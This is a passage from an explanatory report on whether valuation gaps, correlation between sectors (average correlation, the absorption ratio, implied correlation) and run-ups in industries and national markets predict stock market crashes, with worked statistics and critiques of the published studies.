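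Both models' crash probabilities rose too early in the 1990s. The gap model's monthly probability peaked at 12.7% in April 1999, but the crash started in September 2000. If a crash starts in a given month, forecasting 10% instead of the usual 0.7% lowers the squared error by about 0.18, from 0.986 to 0.81. If no crash starts, it raises the error by about 0.01. Eighteen months of false alarms therefore cancel out the gain from one correct warning.

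Monthly scoring heavily penalizes a forecaster who correctly identifies the danger but misses the date by a year. When Roberts used a one-year horizon, the model's Brier score was 0.060, 18% better than the 0.073 for the average crash rate, but that comparison was in-sample. In the monthly out-of-sample test, he also tried giving crash months ten times as much weight, reasoning that missing a crash is worse than a false alarm. The gap model then scored 0.059, better than the 0.061 for the past crash rate.

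The benchmark also adds some uncertainty. Roberts tried fixing the response of prices to a 1% rise in earnings at values from 1.00% to 1.20%, and the model fitted past crashes about equally well each time. But the normal ratio never changes if the response is 1.00%, and rises by about 35% between 1920 and 2015 if it is 1.20%. We can't tell from past crashes which value is right, and the two would give quite different estimates of how overpriced shares are today.

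The gap was useful as a trading rule only at extremes. Roberts simulated an investor who moved from shares to long-term bonds whenever prices were more than a chosen percentage above the benchmark. Over 1871-2015, any cutoff below roughly 60% reduced total return. Higher cutoffs helped, but they kept the investor out of shares mainly in two periods, October 1928 to October 1929 and October 1996 to May 2002. An investor would have had to know in advance that 60% was the right cutoff.

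Out-of-sample, the gap ranked months by risk better than it estimated crash probabilities. Over 1920-2015, it gave a higher probability to a month in which a crash started than to a month without one 81% of the time. The figure was 97% before 1950, 63% in 1950-1989 and 75% after that, but each period had only two or three crashes. Roberts warns that this ranking measure is not fully valid out-of-sample, since a level that looked extreme in one period can be ordinary in the next.

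## Measuring correlation between sectors, and whether it rises before a crash

Valuation ratios can stay high for years. The monthly crash probability in Roberts's model peaked seventeen months before the crash of 2000 began. Correlation between sectors can change within weeks, so it might help predict when a crash will begin, but only if it rises before prices fall. Most of the evidence suggests that it rises mainly while prices are falling.

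### Three measures

The simplest measure is the average pairwise correlation. A researcher takes each sector's daily returns over a window, such as the last 63 trading days, calculates the correlation r for every pair of sectors, and averages the results. With N sectors,

average correlation = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × (sum of r over all pairs)

The S&P 500 has 11 sectors, which form 55 pairs. Each pair's correlation is estimated from a window of daily returns that moves forward each day. If a pair's true correlation is 0.3, an estimate from 21 days has a standard error of about 0.2, so readings of 0.1 and 0.5 would both be unremarkable. With 252 days the standard error falls to about 0.06, but most of the data are months old. Averaging over the 55 pairs removes only some of the error, because the same few days of market-wide moves affect every pair.

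The absorption ratio comes from principal components analysis, a method that looks for a few common factors behind many series. The first factor is the weighted mix of sectors with the largest variance, where the squares of the weights add up to one. The next factor is the mix with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many factors as sectors. Then

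absorption ratio = (variance of the first n factors) / (total variance of all N sectors)

Suppose each of the 11 sectors has a variance of 1 and every pair has the same correlation r. The first factor gives each sector a weight of 1/√11. Its variance is the sum of 11 variances and 110 covariances, divided by 11, which is (11 + 110r) / 11, or 1 + 10r. The total variance is 11, so the first factor absorbs (1 + 10r) / 11 of it. This share is 36% when r is 0.3 and 82% when r is 0.8.

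Implied correlation uses option prices instead of past returns. An option costs more when traders expect bigger price swings, so its price implies a volatility for the months ahead. If sectors move independently, their swings partly cancel and the index moves much less than they do. In the same simplified market, the variance of an equally weighted index is (1 + 10r) / 11 times the variance of one sector. Rearranging gives

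implied correlation = (11 × (index volatility / sector volatility)² − 1) / 10

If options imply a volatility of 20% for each sector and 13% for the index, the implied correlation is 0.36. For an index whose members have different weights w and volatilities σ, the formula is

implied correlation = (index variance − sum of w²σ²) / (sum of wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼ over all i ≠ j)

In the simplified market, the three measures contain the same information:

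| Correlation between sectors | Share of variance absorbed by the first factor | Index volatility if each sector has 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6.0% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 14.8% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 18.1% |

In real markets, implied correlation can differ from the correlation investors expect, because it also reflects what they will pay for protection against a market-wide fall. If strong demand for that protection raised the index's implied volatility from 13% to 16%, the implied correlation would rise from 0.36 to 0.60, even if nobody expected sectors to move together more closely.

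The absorption ratio has a different weakness because it reacts to volatility as well as correlation. Suppose the 11 sectors are completely uncorrelated, but one of them becomes three times as volatile as the others. Its variance is 9 out of a total of 19, so the first factor absorbs 47% of the total variance. The ratio would be the same if all the sectors were equally volatile and every pair had a correlation of 0.42. A boom in a single industry could therefore look like sectors moving together. Researchers can avoid this by scaling every sector to the same variance first.

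### The absorption ratio as a warning

In *Principal Components as a Measure of Systemic Risk*, Kritzman, Li and colleagues (2011) applied the absorption ratio to 51 US industries made up of 632 large and mid-sized companies, using a window of 500 trading days. They kept the first ten factors, about a fifth of the number of industries.

Their signal is a sudden change in the ratio, which they call the standardized shift:

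shift = (average ratio over two weeks − average ratio over one year) / standard deviation over one year

A spike is a shift of at least 1. Suppose the ratio has averaged 75% over the past year with a standard deviation of 2 points. A two-week average of 78% gives a shift of 1.5 and counts as a spike. If the standard deviation had been 5 points, the same rise would give a shift of 0.6 and not count. Like Lleo and Ziemba's valuation signal, this one depends on the indicator's recent past, so a ratio that stays high stops giving signals.

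Kritzman and colleagues found that a spike in the ratio came before most of the worst falls in the US market. Stocks lost value on average after a spike and gained on average after an equally large drop in the ratio. The trading rule they based on this normally holds half stocks and half government bonds, but it holds no stocks after a spike and only stocks after a large drop in the ratio.

### How many spikes came to nothing

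An investor who sees a spike wants to know how often a fall follows. The share of falls that came after a spike answers a different question. The two are linked by

P(fall | spike) = P(spike | fall) × P(fall) / P(spike)

The missing number is P(spike), the share of all days on which the shift is at least 1, and it is probably large. A 500-day window replaces only one return each day, so within a year the ratio moves much like a random walk. For a random walk, the shift would be at least 1 about a quarter of the time, even though the series contains no information about the future.

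In the most favourable case, a spike came before every one of the worst 1% of months. If spikes were present a quarter of the time, the chance of such a month after a spike would then be 1 × 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%. That is four times the base rate, which would be useful, but 96 out of 100 spikes would still be false alarms. If a spike came before only half of the worst months, the chance would be 2%.

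The average return after spikes can also be negative when most spikes are false alarms. Suppose nine spikes are each followed by a month with a 1% gain, and a tenth by a month with a 17% loss. The average return is −0.8%, even though nine of the ten spikes were false alarms.

The data also contain fewer separate falls than bad days. The absorption ratio series in the original article runs from 1998 to January 2010, about 3,000 trading days, so the worst 1% is about 30 days. Around half of those came in the last four months of 2008, and a single long spike in the ratio could precede all of them.

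### Tests by other researchers

*Technical Appendix to “Asymmetric Beta Comovement and Systematic Downside Risk”* (2014) comes closest to repeating the original study. It rebuilds the ratio from 49 US industries for 1986 to 2011, using three-year windows and ten factors. With the original two-year window, the rebuilt series closely matches the earlier one over the years they share.

The appendix then uses the ratio to forecast the market's return over the next month. In 1986-1999 a high ratio was followed by lower returns, as Kritzman and colleagues would expect, but in 2000-2011 it was followed by higher ones. Neither relationship was statistically significant. Out of sample, the ratio's monthly forecasts had an R² of −14.8% in the earlier period and −1.5% in the later one, so the past average return was the better forecast in both.

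The appendix's preferred indicator, which measures how much industries' sensitivities to market falls move together, did much better at first. Its monthly out-of-sample R² was 7.4% in the earlier period but −2.5% after 2000. Neither result rules out a link between the ratio and crashes, because a higher chance of a crash need not lower the average return. But the trading rule relies on lower average returns after a spike, and the appendix gives little reason to expect them.

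*Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages* (Apps, 2020) looked at ten large European banks and insurers from the end of 2005 to June 2009. One factor accounted for between 53% and 79% of the variance in their returns, a share called the absorption ratio. The ratio climbed to a peak between July 2007 and September 2008, but the index of European financial shares had begun to fall in May 2007. From October 2008 the ratio declined while the index kept dropping.

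Apps also found spikes, meaning a shift of at least 1, on 54% of the days when the index fell more than 1%, but on only 39% of the days when it fell more than 3.5%. Apps concludes that the ratio was not an early warning. This is a weak test of a measure designed for the whole market, because it covers one crisis and ten companies in a single industry. Apps also does not report how often spikes occurred on ordinary days, so these percentages have no benchmark.

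Analysts disagree about whether the absorption ratio rises before a crash. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Absorption Ratio*, an article by a company that sells portfolio software, quotes the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. In 2012 the office examined four crises and found that the ratio tended to drift upward beforehand and then jump on the day of the event. Portfolio Optimizer calculated the ratio for nine US sector funds from 2000 to 2022 and found that it tended to fall just before a crash, spike during it and stay high afterwards. The article adds that the office described the ratio as rising before the 1929 crash, although the office's own chart seems to show it falling.

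Portfolio Optimizer still got good results from a trading rule that holds more cash when the ratio is high relative to its history. The largest loss was about 15%, compared with 55% for an investor who held shares throughout. Part of the reduction came from holding fewer shares, about 50% of the portfolio on average. A portfolio that always held half its money in shares would have lost about a third. The rest may reflect real timing skill, but the company doesn't reveal how it decides what counts as high, and any rule that sells partway down does well in a long crash such as 2008. A short crash leaves much less time to sell. In 2020 the S&P 500 was already 13% below its peak after seven trading days.

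A rise in correlation during a fall can still be useful for measuring risk. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Market Rank Indicator* describes how Figini and colleagues compared four measures for forecasting a portfolio's value at risk 20 days ahead. Value at risk is the loss that the portfolio should rarely exceed. The market rank indicator, which rises as returns depend on fewer independent sources, did better than both the absorption ratio and the average correlation.

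### Nineteen measures of risk in the financial system

Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, tested 19 measures of risk in the financial system, including the absorption ratio of the 20 largest US financial institutions. They tested the measures as predictors of economic downturns, not stock market crashes. Specifically, they tried to forecast the 20th percentile of the unexpected part of the next quarter's growth in industrial production, the level it falls below one time in five.

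The out-of-sample R² compares each forecast with the 20th percentile of past data. A negative value again means the indicator made the forecast worse.

| Measure | Forecasts from 1950 | Forecasts from 1976 | Forecasts from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption ratio | −3.1% | −8.9% | −3.8% |
| Volatility of large financial firms | 3.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Turbulence (how unusual recent returns are) | 3.6% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
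| CatFin (potential losses across financial firms) | 5.7% | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| All measures in one regression | −58.2% | −36.9% | 7.1% |
| Weighted index of all measures | 6.4% | 13.0% | 15.0% |

Putting every measure into one regression failed badly because it fitted the quirks of past data. The weighted index instead combines the measures into a single number, weighting each by how closely it has been related to bad outcomes. The index beat most of the individual measures, but CatFin did slightly better in the periods starting in 1976 and 1990. The index was also weaker outside the US, with an R² of 1.0% for the UK and 4.6% for the euro area.

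The absorption ratio did better in Europe, with an R² of 6.3% for forecasts from 2000. That sample was short and included the financial crisis, so the result may reflect little more than a high ratio when the economy collapsed.

Giglio and colleagues also tested whether past values of one measure help to forecast another, to see which measures move first. In the US, the absorption ratio helped to forecast seven of the other measures, and four helped to forecast it. In the euro area, it helped to forecast one, and six helped to forecast it. The evidence that the ratio leads other signs of stress is therefore mixed.

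They also suggest why a good indicator might fail such tests. The US central bank tended to cut interest rates sharply after their index rose, and if those cuts prevented some downturns, accurate warnings would look like false alarms. The argument is plausible, but it can be used to excuse any failed indicator. It also applies to all 19 measures, so it can't easily explain why the volatility measures succeeded and the absorption ratio did not.

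### Why correlation rises when prices fall

Correlation can rise during a fall even if the links between markets stay exactly the same. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, showed this with two stock markets. Suppose the return on market y depends on the return on market x:

y = a + bx + e

Here b is the strength of the link and e is everything that affects only y. The squared correlation between x and y is the share of y's variance that comes from x. If the correlation is 0.40, 0.16 of the variance comes from x and the other 0.84 comes from e.

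Now suppose the variance of x quadruples in a crisis, while b and the variance of e stay the same. The part of y's variance that comes from x rises from 0.16 to 0.64, and the total rises from 1 to 1.48. The squared correlation is 0.64 / 1.48, or 0.43, so the measured correlation is 0.66. In general, if the variance of x rises by a factor of 1 + δ, a correlation of ρ becomes

measured correlation = ρ × √((1 + δ) / (1 + δρ²))

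A researcher can run the formula backwards to find the correlation that would have been measured in calm conditions:

adjusted correlation = measured correlation / √(1 + δ × (1 − measured correlation²))

With a measured correlation of 0.66 and a δ of 3, this gives 0.40 again.

Forbes and Rigobon define contagion as a significant increase in the link between markets after a shock. Using ordinary correlations, they found contagion in several countries after the US crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997, but they found almost none using adjusted correlations. They concluded that the markets had been closely linked all along.

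They also describe an earlier study by Lee and Kim, which found that the average weekly correlation among twelve major markets rose from 0.23 before the 1987 crash to 0.39 afterwards. By the formula, correlation could rise this much with no change in the links between markets if the variance of the shared shock grew to 3.2 times its earlier level, making the typical shock 1.8 times as large. Volatility can easily rise that much around a crash.

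The same effect applies to sectors. Suppose the market accounts for 30% of each sector's variance, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.3. If the market's variance quadruples and the sectors' own variance stays the same, the correlation rises to 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63. The first factor's share of the variance rises from 36% to 67%, although no sector has become more sensitive to the market. If the sectors' own variance had also quadrupled, the correlation would have stayed at 0.3. Correlation between sectors rises when shared movements grow faster than separate ones, and a market-wide fall is a large shared movement.

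Long windows keep the absorption ratio high after the fall is over. Suppose the market moves four times as much as usual for 21 trading days, which makes its variance 16 times as large. In an equally weighted 500-day window, average market variance rises by 63%, the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.41, and the first factor's share of variance rises from 36% to 46%. The share stays near 46% until the 21 days leave the window nearly two years later. This may explain why Portfolio Optimizer found that the ratio stays high after a crash. A high ratio therefore often reflects a crash that has already happened.

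### Controlling for volatility

The adjustment for volatility can also overcorrect. Forbes and Rigobon assume that everything that moves market x passes through to market y in the same proportion. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia, in *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, allow for shocks that affect only x. They tested the effect of the Hong Kong crash of October 1997 on 17 countries and found contagion in five.

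Suppose the correlation starts at 0.40, the variance of x quadruples as before, and half of the increase is local trouble that doesn't spread. The shared part of the variance then rises from 1 to 2.5, and if the links between the markets don't change, the correlation rises to only 1 / √(4 × 1.24), or 0.45. A measured correlation of 0.60 would not count as contagion under Forbes and Rigobon's formula, which predicts 0.66, but it would if half of the extra variance were local. The conclusion therefore depends on how much of the first market's extra variance was local, which researchers have to estimate or assume. Forbes and Rigobon (2002), the published version of their paper, says that the adjustment works "under certain assumptions".

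These studies test whether links strengthen after a shock. To serve as a crash warning, correlation must rise before the fall and add information that volatility doesn't already provide. The natural test is whether, among days with similar volatility, crashes follow more often when correlation is high.

*PCA-APT Stress Index for Market Drawdowns* (2026) runs a test of this kind but treats sectors moving apart as the danger signal. It uses 11 US sector funds from 2020 to 2025. The index subtracts the market's return from each sector's return, removes the two main remaining factors, and measures the size of what is left. A high score means many sectors are moving in ways the common factors do not explain. Each day's score uses only factors estimated from earlier data.

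The study counts the days on which the S&P 500 fund fell from less than 10% below its peak to more than 10% below it. When volatility was low, the chance of such a day within the next 21 trading days was about 17% after a high score and 8% after a low one. When both the score and volatility were high, the chance was about 36%. Volatility alone was still the better predictor on average. Reducing share holdings when volatility was high limited losses, but doing so when the score was high did not reduce the largest loss.

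The doubling from 8% to 17% is interesting, but it comes from very few separate falls. The S&P 500 had three drawdowns of 10% or more from a record high during those years, in 2020, 2022-23 and 2025. The method needs 252 days of data before its first score, which excludes the 2020 crash. The index can also cross the 10% line several times during one drawdown, so the number of crossings can overstate the number of separate falls.

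### Warnings at both ends

Kritzman and colleagues treat a high or rising ratio as a danger sign and a low one as a sign of resilience. In 2026, however, several market strategists treated low correlations as a warning.

In August, Simon White, a macro strategist at Bloomberg, warned that correlations between US shares could jump and push the market into a more volatile state, according to *策略师警告：Gamma极其不稳定* (Li Jia, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Correlations were low because a few very large companies drove the index while individual shares swung widely on news about AI.

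The mechanism involves the dealers who sell options to investors and trade shares to offset their own risk. Depending on the options they hold, dealers respond to falling prices either by buying shares, which steadies the market (positive gamma), or by selling, which makes the fall worse (negative gamma). White thought that a drop of 3% to 4% in the index could switch dealers from buying to selling. In this account the rise in correlation is part of the fall, so it gives little warning. White also noted that correlation has sometimes risen while prices were going up, though less often.

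In October, *野村警告：美股指数“严重失真”* (Dong Jing, 2026) reported a similar concern from Charlie McElligott, a strategist at the Japanese bank Nomura. Correlations were close to their lowest levels of the past year. The article also cites Brian Garrett of Goldman Sachs, who said that realized correlation, which is calculated from actual returns, had been this low in only two other periods in the past 25 years. The first was just before the 2007-08 financial crisis, and the second was in the weeks before February 2018, when a sudden jump in volatility wiped out funds that had bet on calm markets.

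An index can have low volatility even when its individual shares move a lot. In the month before the article, the S&P 500 moved only 0.8%, while its average member moved 8.9%. The index formula predicts this pattern when shares are volatile but uncorrelated. In such a market, a rise in correlation alone would make the index much more volatile. In the simplified market with 11 sectors and a sector volatility of 20%, increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises index volatility from 6% to nearly 15%.

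This is a reasonable argument that calm can end abruptly, but it does not show that calm predicts a fall, and the two historical cases add little. Based on Lleo and Ziemba's count of 10% falls, there is about a 9% chance that two randomly chosen dates would both be followed by a 10% fall within a year, and about a 26% chance within two years. The number of cases also depends on how a crash is defined. The S&P 500 fell about 10% in early 2018 and nearly 20% later that year, so only one of the two cases counts if a crash means a fall of at least 20%.

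The date of the warning is also unclear. If correlation was already that low at the start of 2017, an investor who sold then would have missed a 19% gain that year, and even at its low in February 2018 the S&P 500 was about 15% above the selling price.

Some evidence supports treating low correlation as a warning. Portfolio Optimizer's ratio tended to fall before crashes, and the 2026 preprint found more drawdowns after sectors moved apart. But a forecaster who counts both low and rising correlation as successful predictions must also count the false alarms from each. If correlation gave a "too low" signal at random about once every two years, and the forecaster allowed a year for a crash to follow, a fall on a random date would have a 39% chance of coming within a year after a signal. Adding an equally frequent "too high" signal would raise that chance to 63%, so the forecaster could find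 a warning before most crashes even though the signals were random.

The shift used by Kritzman and colleagues makes this worse. After a long quiet period the ratio has a small standard deviation, so even a modest rise from a very low level can count as a spike. The same market could trigger one warning because correlation is near a record low and another a few weeks later because correlation is rising again.

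A forecaster can avoid this by choosing the direction before looking at the results. The rule might read, "A signal occurs when the average pairwise correlation of the 11 S&P 500 sectors over 63 trading days falls below the 5th percentile of its values over the previous ten years. It is a hit if, within 12 months, the index closes at least 10% below its highest close since the signal." A forecaster who believes that high correlation is also dangerous should write a separate rule for it and publish both records. The forecaster should also compare each rule with a volatility signal that is on for the same share of the time, because volatility is easier to calculate and has often done better.

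## Adding cases from industries and other countries

The US market has crashed too rarely to settle whether an indicator works, so researchers have looked for more crashes among its dozens of industries and the dozens of stock markets in other countries. Greenwood and colleagues count only three episodes since 1925 in which the whole US market returned more than 100% in two years, but 40 in which a single industry did so and also far outperformed the market. These 40 cases are the best evidence that a large price rise makes a crash more likely, though the strength of that evidence depends on how many of them are independent of one another.

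### Forty industry run-ups

Greenwood and colleagues sorted US companies into 48 industries and followed their monthly returns from 1926 to 2014. An industry entered the sample in the first month when its two-year return was at least 100% and beat the market's by at least 100 percentage points. It also needed at least ten companies and a gain of at least 50% over five years, which kept out most industries that were only recovering from a slump. An industry could not enter again for two years, so that one long boom would not be counted many times.

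Of the 40 run-ups, 21 were followed by a crash, meaning the industry fell at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. Across all industries and months, the chance of such a crash within two years was 14%, so one was nearly four times as likely after a run-up. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost 20% or more in a single month.

The study also used other thresholds and repeated the test on sectors in other countries. In this table, a "further boom" is a two-year return at least 40 percentage points above the return on short-term government debt.

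| Two-year gain, both in total and above the market | US run-ups | Crashed | Further boom | Run-ups abroad | Crashed | Further boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% | 29% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% | 26% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% | 26% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% | 23% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% | 16% |

The rows are not separate tests, because a boom that reaches 150% has already passed 50% and 100%. The last row mostly contains the strongest booms from the rows above it, measured at a later date. Some of the increase in crash risk arises because a forecaster who calls a boom later is usually closer to its peak.

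Yet industries that had a 100% run-up returned 0% on average over the next two years, the same as the market over the same periods. The 21 that crashed lost 42% on average, and the 19 others gained 46%. Greenwood and colleagues therefore accept Fama's claim about average returns but reject the idea that nobody can predict a crash.

Over an average two-year period, US industries beat short-term government debt by 21 percentage points, but after a run-up they trailed it by 10. The study reports that this 10-point shortfall is not significantly different from zero. That comparison may understate the evidence, because the shortfall is nearly three standard errors below the average 21-point gain. Investors who moved from the booming industry into the rest of the market gained little on average, because the market also did badly. Those who moved into cash did better.

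The peak was still hard to time. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked, about six months after the industry entered the sample. Shares in precious metals companies more than doubled after December 1979. Computer hardware entered in March 1999 and rose another 113% over 17 months, then fell 68% from its peak. An investor who sold in March 1999 missed the rise but avoided a 32% loss over the next two years.

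The low share of further booms in the table also partly reflects how Greenwood and colleagues define them. A crash can start from any peak during the two years, while a boom depends only on the price at the end, although they call the definitions symmetrical. Computer hardware therefore counts as a crash and not as a boom. The table counts seven booms, but by their list of cases, at least 18 of the 40 industries had risen another 40% at some point within the two years, before subtracting interest. Six of those 18 then crashed.

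### What the crashing run-ups had in common

If half of all run-ups crash, the next step is to look for traits that distinguish those that crash from those that don't. Greenwood and colleagues measured eleven traits when each industry entered the sample. These are the averages for some of these traits. The volatility and trading figures are percentile ranks, so 50 means the industry's typical firm was in the middle of the whole market.

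| Trait | US, crashed | US, did not crash | Abroad, crashed | Abroad, did not crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility rank | 51 | 49 | 58 | 42 |
| Change in volatility rank over a year | +9 | −3 | +9 | +3 |
| Firms that had issued shares in the past year | 34% | 22% | 57% | 43% |
| Acceleration, in percentage points | 123 | 91 | 194 | 113 |
| Market CAPE | 25.5 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 20.0 |
| Trading volume rank | 67 | 70 | 59 | 57 |

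Rising volatility may reflect disagreement about what an industry is worth, and share issuance may rise because managers sell new shares when they think buyers are overpaying. High trading volume did not help distinguish the run-ups that ended in crashes, because volume was high in nearly every run-up. Sales growth did not distinguish them in the US cases either.

Two of the traits are less informative than they look. Acceleration is the two-year return minus the first year's return, so it measures how much of the gain came late. In the US, the industries that crashed had gained 172% on average over the two years, and the others 141%. Subtracting acceleration leaves nearly equal first-year gains of 49% and 51%. The industries that crashed accelerated more because their run-ups were bigger, and the earlier table already showed that bigger run-ups crash more often.

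The average CAPE was higher before run-ups that ended in a crash mostly because of one boom. Five of the 21 crashes followed run-ups in 1999 and 2000, when the market's CAPE was about 42. Without those five, the average CAPE before a crash would be about 20, close to the 19.1 before run-ups that did not end in a crash.

Greenwood and colleagues write that run-ups among younger firms crashed more often, but in their US figures, the industries that crashed had older firms. Only their international results fit the claim. A related trait, how much an industry's younger firms outperformed its older ones, was associated with crashes in the expected direction in both samples. Six of the eleven traits tested remained statistically significant in the US, and eight abroad, after a correction for multiple testing.

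The sample from abroad covers 107 run-ups in 31 countries between 1987 and 2012, of which 53 crashed. The ordinary two-year crash risk for these sectors was 24%, so the risk after a run-up was about twice the ordinary level, compared with nearly four times in the US. Average returns were again unremarkable, at 7% over two years. The volatility and price traits predicted crashes in the same direction as in the US, and the level of volatility, which had not helped predict crashes there, was the strongest predictor.

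This check is helpful but not independent, because about 88% of the data come from 1996 or later and many countries shared the technology boom of the late 1990s and the commodity boom of 2007. The timing did vary. German technology shares entered the sample in March 1998, 23 months before their peak, while in Switzerland the method happened to pick the peak itself.

### National markets, and why the numbers differ

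Goetzmann (2015) asked a similar question about 41 national markets. In 460 cases, a market doubled over three calendar years. Five years later, 10.4% of these cases had lost at least half their value, erasing the gain, and 21.7% had doubled again. Nesvisky (2016), in *Market Bubbles*, a summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, emphasizes how low the 10% figure is.

The base rate for a market halving within five years was 6.3%, so the risk was about two-thirds higher after a three-year boom. After a doubling in a single calendar year, the five-year risk was 15.3%, well over twice the base rate. Markets were about as likely to double after these one-year booms as at other times (26.4% against 25.7%). Goetzmann is right that most booms do not end in a crash, but the same figures support forecasts of a higher risk after a boom.

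Greenwood and colleagues found that 53% of run-ups crashed, compared with 10% in Goetzmann's study. They attribute the gap to their separating crashes from low returns, since a price can rise, crash and still end up near where it started. Both studies list their cases, so each study's rule can be applied to the other's list. This table uses Goetzmann's 72 one-year doublings.

| Rule | 72 national doublings | 40 industry run-ups |
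|---|---|---|
| At least 50% lower one year later | 3 (4%) | 2 (5%) |
| At least 50% lower two years later | 6 (8%) | 8 (20%) |
| Fell at least 40% from a peak within two years | At least 15 (21%) | 21 (53%) |

The two studies agree almost exactly under the strictest definition. The national figure rises from 4% to at least 21% under the loosest one, so definitions explain much of the gap. Part of the remaining gap comes from Goetzmann's use of year-end prices, which leave out any fall that began and ended between two Decembers. A national market should also fall less than a single industry that has just doubled, because its industries do not all crash at once.

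Currency movements add some noise to the national figures. Goetzmann measured most returns in dollars, and the dollar lost much of its value in 1933-34 and again after 1985. Twelve of the 72 doublings happened in 1933 or 1985, some of them partly because the dollar fell. Leaving out all twelve raises the share that had halved after five years only slightly, from 15% to 17%.

### Crashes, or just bigger swings?

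In the industry half of their 2026 study, Goetzmann and colleagues repeated the run-up test on older and newer data. For 1871-1938 they used 68 industry indexes from the Cowles Commission, an economics research group founded in the 1930s. For 1926-2024 they used the 49-industry classification that Greenwood and colleagues had started from. With nearly the same definition of a run-up, they found 52 cases in the older data and 48 in the newer, only eight more than the original 40 despite twelve more years of data.

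In both periods, average prices went flat after a run-up, as in the first study. The older data provide a fairly good test because the run-up rule came from later data. However, the two samples overlap in the late 1920s, so both include the 1929 crash.

Goetzmann and colleagues then compared the returns of industries in the 12 months after they had doubled within a year with the 12-month returns of all industries at all times. Large losses were much more common after a boom, but so were large gains. They conclude that a boom mainly predicts volatility. Either booms happen in industries whose prices always swing widely, or they happen during periods of wide swings that have not ended yet.

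An invented example shows the difference between this view and a plain crash warning. Suppose an industry's yearly return follows a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%. The chance of losing 40% or more and the chance of gaining 60% or more are each 0.6%. If a boom doubles the standard deviation to 40% without changing the average, both chances rise to about 11%. If the boom also lowers the average to −10%, the chance of the large loss rises to 23% and the chance of the large gain drops to 4%.

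Greenwood and colleagues believe that the last of these cases is correct. In their data, the chance of a further boom did not rise with the size of the run-up, and the whole distribution of later returns shifted toward lower returns. They also compared industries with the same past volatility and found that those with a run-up still crashed much more often. This rules out the possibility that run-ups simply pick out industries that had always been volatile, but a run-up could still predict higher volatility in future.

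The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. When Goetzmann and colleagues used plain returns for 1926-2024, the distribution after a boom was wider and shifted to the left, with a significantly lower average. The shift disappeared only when they subtracted the market's return. Greenwood and colleagues subtracted the interest rate instead when they counted further booms, so their figures still include the market's losses. Together, the results suggest that a booming industry becomes more volatile relative to the market, and that the market tends to do badly at those times.

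Whether an investor should sell on a warning depends on whether it predicts only higher volatility or also lower returns. If only volatility rises, selling avoids some crashes but misses an equal number of booms, and a direct measure of volatility might work just as well. If returns also fall, moving from stocks to cash pays on average. The evidence for lower returns depends on what the whole market did after the few famous booms it has had.

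### How many separate cases there are

Adding industries helps less than it seems to because industries crash together. If n cases have outcomes with a correlation of ρ between every pair, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 48 industries and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.2. With a million industries it would be 3.3. Splitting the market into ever finer pieces therefore soon stops adding information about any one period, and only more periods can help.

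The 40 run-ups fall in 25 calendar years. Nine of those years had more than one run-up, and in eight of the nine, every run-up ended the same way. All three from 1929 crashed, as did all three from 1999 and both from 2000. All four from 1967 survived, and so did all three from 1992. Only 1980 had both crashes and survivals. If each run-up had crashed or survived independently, the probability of this much agreement would have been less than one in a thousand.

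Greenwood and colleagues handle this by clustering their standard errors by calendar year. For the crash rate, each run-up differs from the average of 0.525 by +0.475 if it crashed and by −0.525 if it did not. The ordinary formula squares each difference and adds the squares. The clustered formula first adds the differences within each year and then squares the yearly totals, so the three crashes of 1929 contribute (3 × 0.475)², or 2.03, instead of 3 × 0.475², or 0.68. In both cases, the standard error is the square root of the sum, divided by 40, the number of run-ups.

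The ordinary standard error is 7.9 percentage points and the clustered one is 10.9. The clustered variance is 1.9 times as large, so the 40 run-ups provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. With clustering, the 95% interval for the crash rate widens to roughly 31% to 74%.

Even this treats 1928 and 1929 as unrelated, and does the same with 1999 and 2000. Merging consecutive years leaves 16 separate booms, equivalent to about 19 independent cases. The lower end of the interval is still far above the base rate of 14%, so the main finding still holds. The comparisons between traits are less reliable, because each one splits an already small number of booms into two groups.

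The clustering for the foreign sample is less convincing. The study reports grouping cases by country and year in its text, but by sector and year in its tables. The first method counts technology booms in Germany and Sweden in the same year as independent, and the second does the same for technology and telecom booms within Germany. Neither treats the worldwide boom of the late 1990s as a single event. The same problem affects national markets, where 17 of Goetzmann's 72 one-year doublings happened in 1933, 1985 or 1986.

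For a forecaster who cares about the whole market, the relevant count is these 16 booms. In six of them (1928-29, 1936-37, 1961, 1972, 1999-2000 and 2007-08), every run-up crashed, and a well-known fall in the whole US market followed. So the crashes in the industry data are largely the ones that a study of the whole market would have used anyway. The industry data are useful mainly because they add the other ten booms, which a history of famous crashes would leave out.

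Industry outcomes do not always match market outcomes. Aircraft makers entered the sample in October 1939 and textile companies in May 1946. Neither industry crashed by the 40% rule, but Mishkin and White list market crashes in 1940 and 1946. So a run-up that was a false alarm for an industry crash would have correctly predicted a market crash.

### Crash odds for single stocks

Thousands of companies have listed stocks, and some of those stocks crash every year, so single stocks offer far more cases than industries. Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, use option prices to estimate the chance that a stock will fall by a given amount. They chose single stocks partly because market-wide crash forecasts are hard to test, even with data from other countries, since national markets tend to crash at the same time.

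Investors can combine options into a contract that pays $1 if, say, Apple's shares fall by at least 20% over the next month. If the contract costs 5 cents, the risk-neutral probability of the fall is 5%, ignoring interest. This probability is usually too high, because people pay extra for insurance against bad times. It is most exaggerated when investors are frightened, which is when an accurate forecast would be most useful.

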